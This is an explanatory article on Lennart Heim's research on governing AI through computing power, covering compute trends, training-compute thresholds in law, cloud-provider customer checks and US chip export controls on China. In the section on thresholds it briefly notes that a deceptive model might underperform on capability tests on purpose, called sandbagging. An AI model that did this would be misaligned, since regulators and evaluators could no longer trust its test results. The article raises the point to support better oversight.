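# Lennart Heim on computing power, AI chips, export controls and compute thresholds

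## Who is Lennart Heim, and why does he think AI can be governed through computing power?

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer turned policy researcher. He argues that governments can govern AI more effectively through compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, than through any other input. He studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich, researched how to fit machine learning onto small devices, and co-founded Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that tracks trends in AI. He led the work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to his Lawfare author page from that period.

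Heim worked at RAND, the American policy research institute, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to *Forecasting Like a Pro*, RAND's interview with him. He led compute research there and taught policy analysis at the institute's graduate school, according to The Wire China's *Lennart Heim* page. By spring 2026 he was calling himself an independent researcher. He remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI, whose profile of him, *Lennart Heim*, still lists the RAND job as current.

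### Compute and its units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. People often confuse the two. Heim used to write "FLOPs" for the total but later recommended "FLOP", according to the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*.

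*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for governing compute, cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and the paper assumes that a training run achieves 30% of that speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, while 20,000 of them would need about 39 days.

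Training is when a model learns from data, and inference is each later use of the finished model, such as answering a question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from before ChatGPT that put inference's share at 80% to 90% (Nvidia) and 90% (Amazon's cloud business).

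In 2020, Ben Buchanan called compute, data and algorithms the AI triad. Models learn from the data, and algorithms are the procedures that turn data and compute into a working model. Skilled people have to combine all three, and some accounts count talent as a further input.

### From counting to policy

Heim measured trends in AI's use of computing power before he moved into policy. During a 2021 summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, he spent roughly 300 hours on a four-part series of forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). "Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He called the series a test of his own interest and fit, and said he trusted his view of hardware engineering more than his reading of the broad trends. Using data on 45 systems, he and his collaborators estimated that the compute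 used to train leading systems doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months.

Heim made the policy argument in the third part, *Compute governance and conclusions*, from October 2021. He wrote that compute might be more governable than talent, ideas or data because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of power and cooling water, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He credited these reasons to Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. He also thought that people in AI governance agreed more on keeping compute away from less cautious actors than on most other goals. In a footnote, he guessed that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly and might legally class it as weapons within the next decades. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China a year later.

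Heim expected publicly funded AI groups to start spending on equipment the way particle physicists do. When a reader asked how certain he was, he replied that evidence that algorithmic innovation was the stronger driver of progress would change his mind.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) made the measurements more reliable in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. A constant slope on this plot means that compute doubles at a constant interval. If that interval is T months, compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Their figures are now out of date, so the last row below adds the current rate from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

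| Period and systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all models (19) | 21.3 months | about 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models (72) | 5.7 months | about 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale models (16) | 9.9 months | about 2.3× |
| Since 2020, frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5× |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up sharply with the arrival of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on graphics chips. In late 2015, with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies began training models about a hundred times bigger than the existing trend.

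The evidence for that last break is weak. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. There were only 16 of these models, so the plausible doubling time ranged from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and they said the apparent slowdown among the largest models might be noise. Epoch AI later reported that compute for the top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which suggests that any slowdown did not last, though this figure comes from a different sample.

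Heim told RAND that "when you see an exponential trend, that's when it's time to alert policymakers."

### The argument of the 2024 report

Heim's report with Sastry, published in February 2024, has nineteen authors, including researchers at OpenAI, GovAI and Cambridge and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Heim was one of three corresponding authors. According to an opening note, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so the report does not necessarily reflect his views throughout. The authors also differed widely over which of the policies, if any, they would want. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter piece for GovAI by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, is closer to his own voice. It summarises the report and adds some commentary. Its writers point out that several of the nineteen authors work at OpenAI, which might bias the report towards the interests of AI developers,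 and they call that suspicion healthy.

The argument starts from the claim that AI's capabilities depend heavily on compute. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly as C^(−α) for some small positive α. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same proportion. Developers have responded by using far more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable systems grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. The difference came mostly from spending more on chips. The scaling laws have a limitation that matters to regulators, because they predict error on the training task, but a model's ability at a particular job, including a dangerous one, can improve suddenly.

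An important input can still be impossible to govern. Sastry and colleagues rely on four properties of compute to argue that governing it is feasible.

Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs so much of it in one place. Their example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Frontier AI data centres have since grown much larger. Epoch AI puts the largest known one in November 2026 at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. However, most large data centres run ordinary software, and some could be underground. To learn which model is training inside one, a regulator needs information from the operator.

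Computing power is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while it works on one person's job, nobody else can use that capacity. Data and algorithms have neither feature. Once they are published, anyone can easily copy them, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

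Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. From those numbers they can estimate whether a cluster is big enough to train a given model. Talent can't be measured this way. Measures such as citation counts give a rough idea of which scientists are productive, but they favour older researchers and some fields over others.

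Finally, very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. As long as the chip market stays this concentrated, a rule that binds a handful of firms can reach nearly every advanced AI chip, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it might not.

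They rate compute "high" on all four properties, and don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that compute ranks highest.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think such rules are insufficient for the worst risks. Running a copy of a model takes little compute compared with training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially once the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) have been leaked or stolen. A single use can also do damage far beyond its own scale, for example if somebody designs a pathogen with a model and shares the design. Training happens earlier and in fewer places, so at that stage regulators still have a developer to deal with.

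### What governments could do with it

Heim's reading list, also titled *Transformative AI and Compute*, sorts the options into monitoring, restricting and promoting access to compute. The 2024 report sorts them slightly differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. One proposal is an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip. Every chip would carry a unique identifier, so auditors could trace a missing chip to its last reported owner. A secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build, which reduces the worry about untraceable "ghost chips". How to mark chips cheaply without damaging them was still an open question in 2024. Customer checks by cloud companies would also improve visibility.

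Allocation means changing who gets compute. Public programmes already do this on a modest scale by giving academics computing time. A more ambitious option is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a chosen pace. Officials might review the state of AI every six months and, if they thought it was moving too fast, hold back half of the new orders until the next review. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the purchases would push up prices, that the chips would lose value in storage, and that officials would have a degree of power over a whole technical field that societies rarely give anyone.

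Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations. The report's most striking example is multiparty control of large training runs, in which chips would start a very large job only after several parties, perhaps the developer, a regulator and an independent auditor, had each signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle. The scheme would keep a reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also let any one of the parties block technical progress. The parties would also have to see commercially sensitive details to decide sensibly. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and suitable only for extreme cases, if at all.

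### Dangers and safeguards

Heim and his co-authors discuss the risks of governing compute at length. In the GovAI summary, Heim and colleagues write twice that "some things are better ungoverned." Nearly all of modern life relies on computing, so monitoring it can expose private information, and a regulator's file on every frontier training run would be a valuable target for spies. Restrictions also cost money. Digital businesses have grown partly because nobody needed permission to compute, and a customer check that applies only to the largest users today could cover much of the industry as ordinary usage rises. The gravest worry is concentrated power, since a government or company that controls large-scale compute can use it to favour friends or suppress opponents.

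The main safeguard is to keep the rules narrow, covering industrial-scale AI compute and leaving consumer hardware alone. Such rules would affect only a small share of chips, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for a 10²⁶-operation model, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required reports, would cost at least $100 million. But their calculation uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost over $500 million, more than any hobbyist or university laboratory would spend.

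Sastry and colleagues would also reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and leave the rest to ordinary penalties. In their view, regulators should collect as little information as they need, ideally only a verified yes or no on whether a computation complied. Courts should be able to review regulators' decisions, and the law should protect whistleblowers. A list of controlled chips or a threshold in FLOP can quickly become too loose or too strict, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to revisit both at least once a year.

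## What can compute thresholds and cloud providers do for AI regulation?

A law with a compute threshold puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. To apply it, a regulator has to be able to count those operations, at least roughly.

### Counting the operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, described two methods, and Epoch AI offers a calculator for each. The first starts from the design of the model. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter, or weight, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice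 as much again. The total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under two thirds of the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Training this model would exceed the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

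The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

At a utilisation of 30% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would train the same model in just under 25 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the running time can estimate the total compute without seeing the model, but has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models, but also cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43% to 52%. If the chips in the example had run at 50%, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would have to notify the European Commission. An outsider can therefore use this method to distinguish a small training run from a huge one, but not to determine whether a run close to the threshold exceeds it.

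### Heim's case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds but concede much to the critics. Scaling laws link more compute to lower error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is tight, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

They would still use compute, because better proxies, such as capability tests, come later and are easier to game. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a test, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Compute is harder to game because, with a given algorithm, using less of it produces a weaker model. Outside parties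 can also check compute without learning trade secrets. Since cost rises with compute, a high threshold exempts startups and universities.

Heim and Koessler match the strictness of a rule to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure that is easy to take should trigger only duties that are easy to meet or reverse, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can also start at the threshold, but developers should be able to relax them if the model turns out to be harmless. The safeguards a model finally needs should depend on the test results, not on compute. The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

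They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. An AI system trained with little compute can still discriminate in hiring or breach copyright or privacy.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker is much more critical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay.

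Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits better data and better training techniques, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

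These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. Falcon had over 22 times as many parameters but, by the formula above, took only about five times as much compute. Both used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The example shows that a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year, which Heim and Koessler accept, but it doesn't show that a dangerous model has fallen below a threshold.

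Hooker's other points are harder to answer. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. No government has justified either number. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One of these, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute but did not clearly pose more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

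She also finds the unit poorly defined. Some models route each input to a few specialised parts, called experts, and the rules are unclear about whether the compute for every expert counts. They are just as unclear about what counts when one company trains a model and another continues training it.

Heim commented on drafts of Hooker's essay, and he and Koessler agree with her more than their conclusions suggest. All three think that compute alone shouldn't determine how dangerous a model is judged to be, and they expect regulators to revise the thresholds. Heim and Koessler object that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. She would replace the fixed number with an index that combines compute with tests for specific risks, and would examine the top 5% to 10% of models. Such an index has the weakness that Heim and Koessler find in capability tests, since it can't alert a regulator to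 a training run that hasn't finished. Her criticism doesn't defeat their case for using compute as the *first* measure. But they have no evidence for a particular number either, and can only advise regulators on whether to set it above, at or below the current frontier.

### Thresholds in law

Governments have mostly used thresholds as Heim and Koessler recommend, to decide who must report and test.

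| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security measures and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
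| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Adopt a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |

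The EU AI Act comes closest to using a compute threshold as a filter. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users. Heim and Koessler's one reservation is that the Act also ties risk reduction to the threshold. They want its codes of practice to make the safeguards depend on test results.

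SB 1047 relied more heavily on the compute threshold. It would have required developers to have a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol before training began, when no test could yet show whether the model was dangerous. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Hooker made the same argument. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but mainly requires transparency and places its most extensive requirements on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

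### Reasoning models

In September 2024, shortly after both papers came out, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such models do better when they use more compute on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main dataset. They argued that scaling laws describe this stage, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Measuring every fine-tuned version would also be impractical.

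Both papers rely on the same estimate that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker takes this as proof that thresholds overlook large jumps in risk. Heim and Koessler think that the gains are bounded, that a regulator can allow for them with a tenfold safety margin, and that developers of larger models will stay ahead by using the same techniques. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold, could match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁶.

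The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the consequences depend on where the extra inference happens. If developers use it inside the laboratory to train better models, large training programmes may still matter. If customers use it after release, he thinks it could derail governance based on training thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation and fine-tuning that takes little compute as further ways around a threshold.

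Regulators can fix part of this by counting more than pre-training compute. A recital to the EU's AI Act already includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. The lawmakers chose better on this point than Heim and Koessler, whose advice to count only pre-training now looks dated. But no measure of training compute will capture a user who runs the same finished model with a hundred times more compute.

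How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls the executive order's number a plausible first draft, because the aim was to get a few leading companies talking to the government. But it expects thresholds to fail in any rule that imposes real costs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that holds, a threshold will still identify the leading developers, including those that build reasoning models, but it will be much less useful for identifying a follower who distils one of their models.

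### How many models will cross the line?

A filter also has to exclude most models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, allocated 30% to 40% of it to training models that developers release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

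| Models | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, running total | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, running total | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

They checked the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell inside the 90% intervals. This check offers only limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The medians are probably too low, because the underlying database lists only notable models. But the EU's caseload could be smaller than the figures in the first row, because some of the models will never reach the European market.

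Even 165 models is a small share of all releases, but it is a lot for a regulator that wants to read each evaluation carefully. By 2028, many of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP will also be far behind the leaders. A threshold set relative to the largest model's training compute would keep the number covered steady at about 15 a year. Heim and Koessler discuss this option, and Hooker also wants thresholds that adjust automatically. But a moving threshold can exempt a model because other models have grown, even though it is as dangerous as before. If the risk comes from what a model can do, a regulator should stop scrutinizing it only after learning that models of its kind are safe.

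Heim and Koessler also describe a dilemma about whether to raise or lower the threshold. As algorithms improve, less compute produces the same capability, which is a reason to lower it. But the same progress lets smaller companies train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Thresholds depend on developers reporting honestly, so Heim proposes involving compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that these companies check their customers, as banks do. Before a customer's total use passed a threshold, set at first around the compute used to train GPT-4, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its real owners. It would then keep records and report customers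 that fit a high-risk profile drawn up by the government.

Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate how many operations a customer has run in total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more. Unlike a chip seller, a provider can also cut a customer off at any time, which matters for Chinese firms that rent chips abroad.

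Banking also shows how reporting rules can go wrong. American banks largely ignored theirs for over a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim think a compute scheme would be far less burdensome because it would cover only a handful of providers and customers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers: securing models against theft, recording how much compute each customer uses, verifying what customers tell regulators, and enforcing the rules by refusing or withdrawing service. Providers can easily keep records and close accounts, but they can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Ordinary data-centre security stops opportunistic thieves but probably not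 a state's hackers.

A cloud provider can learn a surprising amount about a customer's computation without seeing its contents. Bills show the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify them. Power draw and network traffic show how heavily the machines are being used and how they communicate. A frontier training run in 2024 would typically have occupied tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably use such signs to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate the compute each consumed. Providers couldn't tell what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a required safety test. "Confidential computing", in which secure hardware verifies facts about a computation without revealing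 its contents, might eventually allow that.

The total compute on a customer's bill can also overstate the size of its largest training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs, because they run many experiments. A customer whose total is over the threshold could truthfully say that it had trained several smaller models, and the provider would need the technical signs, or further evidence from the customer, to check.

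### Splitting the work

Bank customers learned to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit by splitting large sums into smaller transactions, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers, so that each would see only 2 × 10²⁵. It could also open several accounts with one provider through shell companies, or alter the workload so it didn't look like training, though the changes would probably slow it down.

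Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information about their customers with each other. American antitrust law may restrict that, so they ask the government for guidance. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Registers of company ownership and government spot checks would help against shell companies.

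The best protection so far has been physical, because chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Developers therefore want them in one tightly connected cluster, and an order of that size usually involves negotiating with a sales team. Decentralised training, which spreads a run across distant sites, would weaken this protection. Hyperdimensional describes it as a second threat to thresholds, alongside reasoning models.

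The scheme also needs other countries to join, or customers can move to providers under lighter rules. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers at the frontier, since a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company. Several leading developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their provider, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use. But the company keeping the records would then also be the one under scrutiny, so a regulator would still need its own inspectors.

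## What do chip export controls achieve against China, in his analysis?

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. American controls on China cover advanced AI chips, the machines used to make them and the memory the chips need. They also bar TSMC from making such chips for Chinese customers. The first Trump administration restricted sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in 2018. The Biden administration restricted the chips themselves in October 2022 and tightened the rule a year later. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and supplies data fast enough to keep it working.

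Heim doesn't expect chip export controls to keep Chinese companies from building good models. In a spring 2025 RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. He argued that the US would still lead in total compute, which he considered more important.

### Why total compute matters more than the best model

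Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many new products. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can set aside enough for a few big training runs. That leaves it with less compute for serving users, running experiments and supporting rival developers, and few chips to export.

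He also pictures AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available to run them. He writes that with roughly ten times China's compute, the US could put ten times as many to work in fields such as drug discovery and logistics. He expects the controls to matter more as training clusters grow. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip at the time, along with more energy and harder engineering.

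The tenfold figure is on the high side. A chart in the same commentary gives the US 77% of AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-authored, uses public data on about 500 systems and finds shares of 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. Its totals in H100-equivalents are 850,000 and 110,000, or 7.7 to 1. Heim's argument would still hold if the lead were fivefold. A bigger problem is that the paper's data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single new system can shift the shares noticeably. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether that was real. They consider the country figures robust because other data are consistent with them, but warn that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who is using it.

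The prediction about models has held up fairly well. Futurism reports a Stanford finding that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, before Heim's commentary appeared. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a widely used chatbot ranking, and the gap had stayed in single digits for a year.

### What DeepSeek showed

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million. When its cheap reasoning model R1 followed, technology shares plunged and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently.

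Heim and Huang pointed out that serious restrictions on chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. The 2022 rule had contained specification errors, and Nvidia got round it by slightly modifying its existing chips and selling them to China as the A800 and H800. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), first published by The Wire China, Ashley Lin and Heim wrote that DeepSeek had exploited smuggling and gaps in the rules, including the one that allowed those chips, and concluded that the US needed smarter controls. Efficiency gains also help the US, which in Heim's factory analogy can apply the same savings across a much larger stock of equipment.

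The point about timing was fair in early 2025, but it gets weaker every year. Its defenders can still correctly say that China has never gone long without a legal way to buy good Nvidia chips. That makes the position hard to refute, because they can attribute any Chinese success to the latest gap in the controls. The better test is whether Chinese companies are short of compute, and Heim's own argument depends on that.

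### The Diffusion Framework

By January 2025 Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad and building data centres in South-East Asia. The analyst Dylan Patel said that month, on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies.

In its last week, the Biden administration responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the controls to most of the world. Heim analysed it in a RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), and explained it on the podcast. Tier one was the US and 18 close partners, which could buy freely. Tier three was China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, which could buy nothing. All other countries were in tier two, and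 exporters could sell to them through several routes.

| Route into a tier-two country | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Small shipments | About 1,700 H100s, with notice to the Commerce Department |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 H100s per country, shared among all exporters |
| Universal verified end user, for companies based in tier one | At least 75% of the company's AI compute in tier one and at most 7% in any one tier-two country; American companies keep at least 50% at home |
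| National verified end user, for companies based in tier two | A separate authorisation, with its own cap, for each country |

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in tier-two countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. Heim thought these shares mostly preserved the existing distribution, since American companies had well over half of their AI compute at home.

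The framework also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips used to train the model. It exempted published weights. Verified companies had to meet security standards, account for their chips twice a year and admit inspectors.

Heim favored governing the use of computing power as well as the sale of chips, which is why he proposed that cloud companies check their customers. Countries in tier two could still rent the computing power they needed, and the US could cut off their access. He acknowledged that this had drawbacks, and that the controls would cover more and more ordinary products as chips improved and software came to rely on AI.

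On the podcast, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich gave most of the reasons to doubt that buyers would turn to Huawei. He said China couldn't meet its own demand, its factories were two or three generations behind, and customers would have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Heim's database had hardware information for 260 of its roughly 700 systems, and he had found only two that used Huawei's Ascend 910. This is decent evidence about early 2025, though Chinese operators may not disclose which chips they use. Heim's main worry was that officials would assume the gap would last, and he wanted them to keep monitoring it.

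CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* agreed that Huawei couldn't replace Nvidia in the short term. It raised greater concerns about how tier-two countries would react over time, and about resentment among NATO members the US had left out of tier one, such as Poland.

### The Gulf deals and electricity

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025 and promised something simpler. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. The administration preferred deals between governments, which the law firm Steptoe warned could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

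The Gulf plans included a five-gigawatt cluster in the United Arab Emirates. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate, five gigawatts would run about 3.3 million chips, more than 60 times the framework's ordinary cap for a country.

Electricity is a large part of the appeal. In a 2025 RAND report quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim extrapolated that AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027 and 327 by 2030. The world's data centres had a total capacity of 88 gigawatts in 2022. The three warned that American companies might have to build abroad if they couldn't get enough power at home, which could weaken the US advantage in compute and make theft more likely.

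In August 2025 Heim said the US had "kind of got it right" in the Emirates by letting Microsoft build there and sell cloud services. He said this in passing, while contrasting it with chip sales to China, so it doesn't show that he approves of every deal in the Gulf.

### The H20, the B30A and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits, which restricted computing speed but not memory bandwidth. The H20 computes about seven times slower than the H100, but Nvidia gave it six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, one more than the H100 has. The chip is therefore poor for training but very good for inference, where a model has to keep reading from memory as it writes an answer. Reasoning models made it even more useful because their outputs are long.

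The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, and Heim called the ban a big success. That summer the administration changed its mind and granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump called the chip obsolete. Heim disagreed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, but thought the number of chips mattered more than their quality. Huawei was expected to make about 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s. Heim said he might have accepted the sale in exchange for a real concession on security, but not for money.

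He also said that Chinese companies were buying H20s by the million despite their government's discouragement. That claim looked wrong within weeks. Domino Theory reported that Chinese regulators had urged companies not to buy the chip, demand had collapsed, and Nvidia had halted production.

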